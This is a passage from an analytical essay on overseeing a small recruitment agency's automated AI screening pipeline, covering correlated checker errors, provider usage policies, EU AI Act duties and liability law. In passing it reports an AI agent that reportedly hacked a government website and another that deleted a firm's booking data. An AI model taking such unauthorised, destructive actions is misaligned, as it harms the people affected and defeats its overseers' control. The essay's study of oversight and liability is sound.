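Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a second checker. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of the pipeline's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always miss the same errors. The share that gets past both is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong decisions, so either one alone would let through 100 out of 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and 10 get through. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, and 55 get through.

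Nobody knows the correlation for the agency's checkers. Kim and colleagues found that different models' ratings of CVs deviated from human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65, but that measures how models rate applicants, not which faults they miss. The owner could roughly estimate the correlation by running both checkers on the errors her recruiter has found. For the two-column CVs, a different method might help more than a different model. An ordinary PDF program could extract the text a second time, and the pipeline could hold any application where the dates differ between the two versions.

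### Whether a checker can replace a person

Article 14 of the AI Act requires natural persons to oversee a high-risk system, so the agency can't appoint a second AI model as its overseer, but it can use one to help the recruiter. Suppose a checker catches 45 of the month's 50 wrong decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,950 right ones. The recruiter would get about 143 applications, which she could read in seven hours. Nearly a third would contain a real error, compared with one in 40 without the checker, so her attention would be less likely to drift. She would still need to sample the applications the checker didn't flag.

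Naito objects to using AI to check AI, because a checker that can be wrong must itself be checked. A person who approves its results without checking them is vouching for something nobody has reviewed. This is a good argument against an untested checker, but it also applies to human reviewers. If tests on the agency's own cases showed that a checker missed fewer errors than the recruiter, fewer applicants would be wrongly rejected if the checker did the reading. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an error and answer to the people affected. Zhang and colleagues similarly see automatic checks as a minimum standard and not a substitute for human review.

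A checker that compares each refusal with the order record and returns policy might be enough for the lamp shop, which needs no overseer.

### Complaints as error reports

The warehouse applicant knows how long she worked as a supervisor, even if an AI model misreads her PDF. Any mistakes in her CV would be unrelated to how the model reads columns, so she is a valuable checker who is unlikely to miss the same errors as the software. One complaint from her could lead the agency to the fault, and it could then use its logs to find everyone else who had sent a two-column CV.

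But complaints reveal only a fraction of the errors, because rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected. If one in 20 wrongly rejected applicants complained, 50 wrong rejections a month would produce two or three complaints, mixed in with others from people the agency had rejected correctly. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that the pipeline works. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that if a checker never flags anything, no statistical correction can recover the true error rate.

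The people who complain aren't a random sample either. Someone who writes confidently in the local language is probably more likely to object than someone with foreign qualifications, whose CV the software may be more likely to misread. People also rarely report errors in their favour, so the lamp shop will hear about refunds it wrongly refused but hardly ever about those it wrongly paid.

The agency can estimate what share of wrong rejections never lead to a complaint. Whenever the recruiter finds a wrong rejection in her sample, she can check whether that person had complained. If only one in eight had, complaints probably reveal very roughly an eighth of such errors.

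More people will report errors if the agency makes it easy. The law often requires notice and reasons anyway, and these will help if the reasons are specific enough to check. "We recorded one year as a supervisor, and the employer asks for three" gives the applicant something to dispute, unlike "Your experience did not match our requirements."

Her reply must then reach a person, not a no-reply address or an AI call that answers complaints from the same extracted list. The AI would find "one year" in that list and confirm the rejection. The person who reads the complaint needs the power to reverse the decision, and any reversal must come before the employer fills the job.

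The agency could also ask applicants to check their details before it decides. After the second call, the pipeline could email each person the extracted list and allow two days for corrections. Nobody would have to suspect a mistake or feel confident enough to complain, and the recruiter would only have to compare the corrections with the CVs. The warehouse applicant could have seen the missing five years on Sunday night, before the pipeline scored her. Some people would ignore the email, and this check would not reveal a badly chosen cut-off, because every fact on the list could be correct even if the cut-off was wrong.

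## Whether model providers should carry the oversight duty

Every safeguard so far depends on the agency's owner to set it up and act on the results. The company that supplies her AI model has far more staff and money, knows the model better than any customer does, and can change it for all of them at once. Some of the oversight duty might therefore belong to that company. Model providers have already written rules on human review, but those rules bind their customers.

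### What the usage policies ask of customers

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Its *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. This person needs the authority to change the recommendation and enough training or experience to judge it. High-risk recommendations include those for screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting job candidates. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

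If the agency's pipeline runs on Claude, every rejection since then has breached the policy, and no exception applies. One exception covers fixed rules where the model "exercises no judgment about the individual", which includes the cut-off of 65 but not the score. Another lets certain favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, take effect without review, but none of these decisions concerns jobs. A recruiter would therefore have to review the invitations as well as the rejections. The policy also requires the agency to tell applicants that it used AI, a year before the AI Act will.

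The rule used to be narrower. In a 2025 update, Anthropic explained that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses, so an agency that only sent scored lists to employers might have argued that it was exempt. The current policy covers anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of the areas. An earlier version had "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person, so it clearly includes the agency's fifth call, which sends the email. But OpenAI doesn't specify who must review an action or how closely, and a customer could claim that one click is enough. A separate clause prohibits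 evaluating people by their "personal traits", including by profiling. Read literally, this might rule out scoring CVs even with a reviewer, though OpenAI probably didn't intend that, since it accepts automation in employment with human review.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions made "without human supervision" in high-risk domains, including employment, if they seriously harm people's rights. Supervision is a weaker requirement than review. A recruiter who watched the scores come in and could stop the pipeline would arguably comply with the policy, even if she never opened most of the CVs.

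| | What needs a person | What the person must do | Is a supervisor who doesn't read each case enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates | Meaningfully review each recommendation before it takes effect | No |
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions in employment | "Human review", which OpenAI doesn't define | Probably not |
| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights | "Human supervision", which Google doesn't define | Probably |

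These contracts can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's policy requires an agency to read every application, which would take a recruiter about 100 hours a month. The British rules don't require this, and the AI Act probably doesn't either.

The policies leave all of that work to the customer. Anthropic makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of each decision and users responsible for what their agents do. Green warned that human oversight lets an organisation and its software supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, and here the supplier has arranged this in advance. The warehouse applicant gains little from the policy, because she isn't a party to the contract and normally couldn't enforce it.

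The lamp shop has much less to do. Refunds aren't on Anthropic's list, so nobody has to review them, but the shop must tell customers if an AI agent is writing to them directly.

### What a model provider can see

All three companies monitor for misuse and can restrict a customer who breaks the rules. Anthropic can warn customers, slow or limit their access, or cut them off. According to Google's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated detection and human review to find violations, then notifies the customer and may impose restrictions for repeated violations. Customers can appeal.

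It is hard to find evidence that any of the three providers enforces its rule on human review. Google's help page lists examples of misuse that include scams, privacy violations and attempts to bypass safety protections, but not unsupervised decisions. None of the three policies gives the number of customers sanctioned for lacking a reviewer. A business owner who read the policies could reasonably conclude that nobody would check whether the business had one.

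OpenAI used to learn more in advance, because developers had to submit their applications and wait for approval. According to the changelog of its policies, OpenAI ended the wait in October 2022 and stopped requiring registration two weeks later, relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. A provider can use an application form to ask who will read the rejections, but a provider that relies on monitoring has to infer this from traffic, where a missing reviewer leaves almost no trace.

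The agency's pipeline sends 10,000 requests a month, five for each application. The model provider could easily tell from the third request that someone is scoring a job candidate, but it couldn't tell whether a recruiter checks the replies before they are sent. If another agency used the same instructions but had a recruiter read every reply in the drafts folder before sending it, the two agencies' requests would look identical. The fifth request only asks for a polite rejection, and ordinary software at the agency decides where the text goes.

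The model provider may not know that the five requests belong together. Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions. Its researchers also could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. These limits matter less for other kinds of misuse, such as writing malware, because a single request is suspicious on its own.

How much a provider can see depends partly on how it designed its products. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it runs that product itself. A provider could let API customers attach a case number to each request and report who reviewed the result and when. Such reports might reveal that a recruiter approved 2,000 applications in three hours. But they would depend on the customer's honesty, and a firm with no reviewer could have its software fill them in.

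### What EU law already requires of suppliers

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to inform the businesses that build on those models, but not to oversee those businesses' decisions. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers to supply documentation that explains a model's capabilities and limitations and helps builders meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the input formats and information about the training data. It doesn't require providers to state how often the model misreads a two-column CV, though that would be more useful to the agency's owner than most of the listed items.

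Article 25(4) covers a wider range of suppliers, including those whose tools, services or components go into a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. The agency is very probably the provider of its own pipeline, so it will need such an agreement with its model provider once the high-risk rules apply to recruitment in December 2027. It could ask for test results on CVs, help tracing faults and notice before the model changes.

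A small business may not get much information from its suppliers. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the Act doesn't specify what suppliers have to share, beyond what compliance requires given the state of the art. A business that rents a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's maker. If an AI agent calls a search engine, the search company may not know it is part of a high-risk system.

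Schnurr also warns that suppliers might stop serving high-risk customers if the duties seem uncertain or excessive. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. They aren't responsible for the paper's contents, but suppliers of AI services have an interest in light duties. The risk is still plausible for a very small customer. If the agency pays 50 euros a month for its AI calls, one hour of a lawyer's time could cost the model provider more than the agency pays in several months.

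Standard terms would help with this. The Act allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. A firm of three would benefit most from a fair template because it has to accept whatever the supplier offers, whereas a bank can negotiate its own contract.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, excluding high-risk uses in the terms may not be enough if the rest of a vendor's material promotes them. The Commission lists usage policies among the documents that determine a system's purpose. All three usage policies allow recruitment as long as a person is involved, so a finished assistant sold under such a policy could well count as intended for recruitment. Its vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system. The consequence for a model that customers reach through an API is less clear, because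 the passage concerns AI systems and a model alone is not a system.

If the final guidelines keep this approach, a cautious vendor could either offer proper support for recruitment uses or ban them in every document it publishes, which would be cheaper. Under a ban, the agency would lose its supplier or carry on in breach of a stricter contract.

More detail should come from separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, meaning the companies that contribute to an AI system. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these guidelines among the documents planned for 2026. They don't appear to have come out by early December.

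### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The strongest argument for moving the duty to model providers draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, and should therefore often place the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. He was writing about who pays for accidents. Applied to oversight, the argument runs roughly as follows:

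1. The duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.
2. Model providers can do this, because they have scale, expertise and data from many customers.
3. Micro-businesses can't, because they have nobody to spare for oversight and no power to negotiate better terms.
4. So the duty should fall on model providers.

The principle behind the argument is sound, but it doesn't single out one company, because a pipeline can fail in several ways. The model provider can probably fix the misreading of two-column PDFs at the lowest cost, since one repair helps every customer. Only the agency can find out at low cost that 65 is a poor cut-off or that its scoring instruction favours the wrong experience. It can also hold its emails until Monday at almost no cost. The warehouse applicant was rejected because a CV was misread and an email then went out unchecked, so either firm might have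 prevented the rejection.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in a 1972 article, *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. They looked for the party best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the result. This points more strongly to the agency than the original test does. The agency's owner knows what a day's delay costs her, while the model provider doesn't know whether a rejected applicant lost a year's wages or a weekend job.

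The claim about scale is strongest for testing. Suppose a new version of the model misreads 10% of two-column CVs where the old one misread 5%. The agency's monthly sample of 299 applications contains about 15 such CVs, so the recruiter would find about 1.5 misread CVs on average instead of 0.75, and she couldn't tell that difference from chance. If the model provider ran both versions on 10,000 two-column test CVs, the errors would rise from about 500 to 1,000. The provider could write the test CVs itself, so it would not need to read real applications.

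Scale helps much less with human review, because the thousandth CV takes as long to read as the first. If 10,000 agencies each needed a sample of 299 applications checked every month, the model provider would need about 150,000 hours a month, or 1,000 full-time reviewers. It would need nearly 7,000 reviewers to read every application. The reviewers also wouldn't know the context, for example that the warehouse accepts time as a deputy supervisor or that another employer has stopped hiring.

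To collect data across customers, the model provider would have to look at more of what they send, and the agency sends CVs that mention illnesses, addresses and trade union posts. Its staff would also be reading the files of applicants who never chose the provider. Providers currently restrict this kind of access. Anthropic, for example, says privacy constraints prevented its researchers from manually inspecting the data behind their study of agents.

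Closer involvement could also change the model provider's legal position. Companies that rent out AI over the internet usually present themselves as processors, which handle personal data only on a customer's instructions. *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, a 2021 article by Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, argues that under EU data protection law these companies are often joint controllers for parts of the processing, because their actual role counts for more than the label in the contract. A model provider that decided which rejections to examine and how to judge them would find it even harder to call itself a processor. Applicants might welcome a second, richer company that answers to them, but the added responsibility would give the model provider a good reason to refuse the job.

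Cobbe and Singh are also concerned about how much power these companies already have over the businesses that depend on them. A duty to police customers would add to that power. To find unsupervised decisions, a model provider would have to track what each business uses AI for, and it could then cut off an agency's access by mistake. The provider may also sell recruitment software that competes with the agency's service.

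The claim about micro-businesses is half right. A three-person firm can't easily spare 100 hours a month for review, but it might manage 15 hours to review a sample, and setting up a delay takes an afternoon. Its weak bargaining position with the model provider is a more serious problem, because the owner can't negotiate the usage policy, insist on keeping the old version of a model or demand test results.

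Companies in a supply chain tend to know the firms they deal with directly and little about anyone beyond them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon" in their 2023 paper *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*. The agency can't see how its supplier trained the model or what changed in the latest version, and the model provider can't see the employer or the applicant. This is a good reason to make suppliers share information, but it also suggests that neither end of the chain could handle all the oversight alone.

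Model providers would probably pass the cost of any oversight duty on to their customers. At 20 euros an hour, 15 hours of sampling a month costs 300 euros, which would raise the agency's monthly bill from 50 euros to 350 if the provider passed on the full cost. That may still be worth paying, but the lamp shop shouldn't have to pay for checks on recruitment. A large provider could also spread compliance costs over more customers than a small one, so a heavy duty might leave micro-businesses with fewer suppliers to choose from.

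Finally, some models have no provider that can monitor their use. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see the requests or cut off access. Article 53 of the Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risks. But as Schnurr notes, the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not extend to general-purpose models, so their developers may owe a written agreement to firms they have never heard of.

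A strict duty on providers of hosted models would also encourage owners to switch to open-weight models they run themselves. The freelancer who connected the agency's five calls could probably make the change in a few days. The law could put the duty on cloud companies that host open-weight models for others, but when an owner runs the model on their own computer, there is no provider to carry it.

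The argument supports making model providers test for common faults, warn customers about changes and supply oversight tools, since the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. It doesn't support making them judge individual applications.

### Anthropic's case against compulsory approval

Legislators could instead require AI products to wait for a person's approval before every action. Anthropic argues it is too early for such rules, citing the shift among its experienced users from approving actions to monitoring the work. It expects compulsory approval to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and wants policymakers to ask whether people are in a position to monitor a system and intervene.

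Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it charges for use and an agent that waits for human approval does less work. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and research on human reviewers also suggests that people who must approve hundreds of routine actions will soon approve them without looking.

The evidence comes mostly from programming, though, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approving actions may be slower or take another form in fields where checking the output requires as much expertise as producing it. Recruitment is such a field, since there is no equivalent test of whether a rejection was right. The argument also assumes that people who stop approving actions start monitoring them, but nobody at the agency approves or monitors them.

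Nine months later, Anthropic adopted a usage policy that requires customers to review every high-risk recommendation before acting on it. The policy is compatible with the earlier argument, because that argument concerned all of an agent's actions, down to editing a file, while the policy covers important decisions and advice. But the policy shows that Anthropic accepts mandatory review of each case when the stakes are high and the customer does the reviewing.

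### Ways to share the duty

If neither the model provider nor the agency can do all the oversight, the law could divide the work among them and other firms. The main options differ in who pays, what the paying firm would need to know, and how the arrangement could fail.

| Design | Main cost | Information needed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults, such as holding rejections overnight | Small one-off cost to the software company, slower replies for applicants | What kind of action comes next | The customer switches them off |
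| Built-in sampling tools | One-off development, plus the customer's reading time | The original file and final decision for each case | Nobody reads the sample |
| Duties on automation platforms | Checks on workflows, passed on in fees | How the steps connect and what they are for | The customer writes its own code instead |
| Pooled or hired reviewers | Wages, shared among several firms | Full case files and each employer's needs | The reviewer lacks authority or independence |
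| Duties triggered by volume or stakes | Checks on selected customers | The number and type of decisions | Customers split their work to stay below the threshold |

Default settings take little effort to add, and many people never change them, though experienced Claude Code users often turn off the approval request that appears by default before each action. A default that interrupts people less should last longer. Holding only rejection emails until the next working day would not interrupt the owner, so she would have little reason to remove the delay. If the agency's own software sends the emails, the model provider can't add this delay, so the email service or the software that connects the pipeline's calls would have to add it.

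A sampling tool would save the owner from setting up everything herself. It could draw applications at random, show the recruiter each CV without its score, and calculate the error rate and its margin of error. If it cost 500,000 euros to develop and 10,000 firms used it, each firm's share would be 50 euros, far less than a freelancer would charge to build one. The recruiter would still have to read the files, and the tool should be able to pause the pipeline if she doesn't, because otherwise it could go unused.

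Automation platforms let people connect apps and AI models with little or no programming. Unlike a model provider, a platform running the agency's pipeline would know that the text extraction, the score and the email belong to one workflow, and that nothing pauses between them. It could refuse to start a workflow that rejects job applicants until the owner had named an overseer and added a delay. It would have to examine the instructions in each step to tell a rejection from a newsletter, but it wouldn't need to read the CVs.

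Model providers could use their contracts to push platforms to add oversight features. OpenAI now requires prior approval for platforms that give other people direct access to its models, and it could make such features a condition of approval. An application doesn't need approval merely because it uses OpenAI's models for its own features, so some automation platforms may fall outside the requirement. No duty on platforms would cover a freelancer's script.

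Pooling addresses the staff shortage more directly than any software. If ten agencies each need 15 hours of sampling a month, they could share one full-time reviewer for about 300 euros each in wages. At an error rate of 2.5%, the reviewer would see about 75 wrong decisions a month, compared with seven or eight at a single agency, and would get much more practice at recognising them. The reviewer might also notice the same fault at several agencies in one week, which would suggest that the model was the cause.

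However, the reviewer would need authority to stop each agency's pipeline and correct its decisions, and rival agencies may be reluctant to give an outsider that power or show them their files. A reviewer paid by the agencies may also hesitate to report bad results. Sampling decisions after the fact would still leave them solely automated. If the agencies needed someone to review every decision before it took effect, as Anthropic's policy requires, one full-time reviewer could cover only one and a half agencies.

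The AI Act and Anthropic's policy both already base duties on stakes by listing sensitive uses. Legislators could add volume as a second criterion. For example, a model provider might have to ask any customer that makes more than 1,000 employment decisions a month for the overseer's name and the latest sample results. This threshold would cover the agency, and the provider could limit its questions to relatively few customers.

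A volume threshold has two problems. The agency could send half its applications to a second model provider, and neither provider would see more than 1,000. An agency with 200 applications a month would escape the checks, although a wrong rejection hurts its applicants just as much. Volume is therefore a reasonable way to decide which businesses to check first, but not which ones the duty should cover.

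These designs work better together, with each firm responsible for what it can see. The model provider would test new versions on awkward CVs and announce changes in advance. The platform would hold rejections until the next working day and draw the sample. A recruiter, shared or not, would read the sample and have the power to stop the pipeline.

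## Who pays when an unwatched pipeline causes harm

The duty to oversee a pipeline applies before anything goes wrong, and a regulator can enforce it even if nobody has suffered. Liability concerns who compensates people after they are harmed. A fine under the AI Act would go to the state, not the warehouse applicant. The agency could still owe compensation for a careless mistake even if it had appointed an excellent overseer. If no applicant found out about a mistake, it could avoid paying anybody despite having supervised nothing.

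Liability can encourage oversight while leaving the method to the owner. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis, argues that companies invest in safeguards, testing and monitoring when they might have to pay for negligence. The agency's owner could choose whichever precaution prevents the most harm for the least money, such as holding rejections until Monday or extracting each CV's text twice. But this works only if she expects people to make claims and has assets to lose if they do.

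### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline would not refund the difference. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

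Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, without explaining why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though press reports have since attributed it to the airline.

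Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision carries limited weight. The law academic Steve Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Sookman (2024), in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step on from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Rivers did not explain what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether testing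 or sampling would have been enough.

The lamp shop should still take the case seriously. If its AI promises a customer 60 days to return a lamp and the real limit is 30, the shop should expect to honour the promise. The case would help the warehouse applicant less. Moffatt relied on a false statement and lost money, whereas the agency misjudged the applicant but told her nothing she relied on.

### Blaming the software

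California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (AB 316), in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument, so the law probably changes few results.

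Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the California Legislature (2025) amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would survive. If the agency were in California, it could argue that the applicant would not have got the job anyway, or that the model provider should have fixed the model's handling of two-column CVs, but it could not blame the model itself.

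Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view of AI agents. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he answered a question about an OpenAI agent that had reportedly hacked an Australian government website. According to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026), he promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", said that audit trails showed agents doing what people had instructed them to do, and argued that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

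Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court decision backs these remarks. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that Ferguson wants to rely on the FTC's existing powers and told lawmakers in April that the agency shouldn't become an overarching AI regulator. Ferguson is also reluctant to hold suppliers responsible for their customers' conduct, and in 2024 dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the agency still pursues companies for false statements about what their AI can do. A small US firm that advertised human review but had no reviewer could face similar action.

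The hammer comparison fits the cut-off because the owner told the software to reject everyone below 65. It fits the misread CV less well because she never told it to read six years as one. She might have to show what she told it to do. In the opinion column *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails that businesses will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits applied.

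### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier to claim for harm from defective software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that anybody was careless.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud. According to the preamble, the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a business that develops a product for its own use, which means the agency and the shop could both be manufacturers of their own pipelines. The model provider could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. But the agency's current pipeline was running before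 the new rules' start date, so they would probably apply to it only after a substantial modification.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which for a pipeline would include its logs. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes a defect if the product malfunctioned obviously in normal use, or did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

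People can claim under the directive only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
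| The agency wrongly rejects an applicant | No | Fault, discrimination or data protection law |
| The lamp shop wrongly refuses a refund | No | Contract or consumer law |
| An AI agent deletes a firm's booking data, as at PocketOS | No, because it is business data | Contract |
| A shop's chatbot gives wiring advice that starts a fire in a customer's home | Possibly | Fault or contract |

The directive might not cover the fire, because it doesn't treat information as a product. The shop could argue that bad advice caused the harm, and the customer could argue that the software behind the advice was defective. Courts will have to choose between these arguments.

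If the shop lost, it might have to pay her in full even if the model provider was also to blame, and no contract could reduce what she receives. The shop could then try to recover part of the money from the model provider under national law. The directive has one concession for micro-businesses and other small firms that supply software components. A manufacturer that builds such a component into its product can agree in advance not to seek money from the supplier. That could protect the freelancer who wrote the shop's script, but not the shop.

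### The applicant's other claims

The warehouse applicant lost a chance to earn money, so she needs another basis for a claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and that nothing has replaced it.

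National courts must therefore decide whether the agency owed her a duty of care, whether it was careless, and whether she can recover a purely financial loss. The answers could differ between countries, because German law generally doesn't compensate strangers for financial loss caused by carelessness alone, while French law has no such general bar.

She would also struggle to prove that she lost a job. Suppose one in 20 candidates the agency puts forward gets hired, and the warehouse job would have paid her 4,000 euros more than she earned elsewhere. She can't show that she would probably have been hired, but her chance was worth 200 euros. Some legal systems compensate people for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld an award of £100 to a woman who had missed an interview for one of 12 acting engagements because the organiser's letter reached her too late.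 But that woman had a contract with the organiser, which a job applicant often doesn't have with the agency.

A claim under the GDPR would be simpler. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial or other damage caused by a breach, and the agency's automated rejections very probably breach Article 22. She would have to prove that the breach harmed her, but not that the owner was careless about PDFs. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a job applicant's case against Quirin Privatbank, that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage. Even so, a claim for a few hundred euros may not be worth a lawyer's time.

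### Whether having no reviewer is negligent

An American court considered an absent supervisor long before AI. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if a precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Hand expected an attendant on board during working hours, when the harbour was busy, but didn't require one around the clock.

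The same reasoning applies to the agency's earlier example, in which 40 of the month's 50 wrong decisions were among the 400 applications with the lowest confidence. Assume that all 50 are wrongful rejections and that each costs the applicant 200 euros on average. A recruiter who reads the 400 and catches 60% of the errors prevents 4,800 euros of harm for 400 euros in wages. Reading the other 1,600 would cost another 1,600 euros and correct six more errors, preventing 1,200 euros of harm. On these invented figures, the agency is careless if it reads nothing but not if it leaves the 1,600 unread. If the average harm were above about 267 euros, the agency would have to read everything to meet Hand's test.

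Running a pipeline without a reviewer probably isn't negligent in itself. The lamp shop could defend doing so if it capped refunds, checked its accounts and answered complaints. The agency would have a much weaker defence, because it has no reviewer, delay, sample checks or alerts. Its defence would be weaker still if the owner had kept the pipeline running after someone complained about two-column CVs.

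Courts may also consider other firms' practices and the relevant rules. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz cautions that conduct that seems reasonable now may look negligent once industry standards become established (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). From December 2027, a breach of the AI Act's oversight rules would probably also help a claimant. If the usage policy of the agency's model provider requires human review, the owner would find it hard to argue that she had not been warned.

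The agency has a better argument on causation. If a reviewer would have caught only 40% of such errors, the applicant can't easily show that one would have caught hers. The research on automation bias could therefore help a business that had no reviewer. The argument would not excuse the agency for failing to hold emails or compare two versions of a CV's text, since those precautions don't depend on a person noticing an error.

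Negligence law gives the owner a weaker incentive than Hand's test suggests, because few of the people harmed claim compensation. If only one in 20 wrongly rejected applicants claims, correcting 24 errors a month saves the agency about 240 euros in compensation, less than the 400 euros it pays the recruiter. An owner who thought only about liability would leave the pipeline unwatched, even though a court would find her negligent. This is a good reason to keep a duty to oversee alongside liability.

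### What the agency could owe and recover

One small claim wouldn't threaten the agency, but a repeated fault might. Suppose its pipeline wrongly rejects 20 people with two-column CVs every month for a year. If all 240 joined a group claim and each received 500 euros for the lost chance and the distress, the agency would owe 120,000 euros, or 40% of its annual turnover of 300,000 euros. Employers might also claim under their contracts if the agency had promised to assess every applicant properly.

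Employers and recruiters can both face claims over the same screening. A US court allowed discrimination claims against Workday, a recruitment software company, to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as the employers' agent. PYMNTS notes that this could make the vendor directly liable as well as the employer. The agency also screens candidates on employers' behalf, so it could not assume that only the employers would be liable.

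The agency would probably recover very little from the model provider. Software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. The agency pays 50 euros a month for its AI calls, so such a cap would limit its recovery to 600 euros, or 0.5% of the 120,000 euros. The cap also reduces the provider's incentive to fix the fault, even where it could do so more cheaply than anyone else.

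Applicants never agreed to the cap. As Frankfurt Kurnit points out, contracts between businesses and vendors don't bind consumers or regulators, and courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that controlled the AI agent in practice. But an applicant who sued the model provider would have to show that it owed her a legal duty, and she may not know which model the agency used.

The agency may not have 120,000 euros either. If it is a limited company with 30,000 euros in assets, the claimants would receive at most a quarter of what they were owed, and the owner would normally keep her house, though a sole trader could lose hers. Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" when its assets can't cover the harm it might cause. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such firms tend to take too little care because they ignore losses they could never pay. Liability is therefore least effective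 when a small firm causes a large harm.

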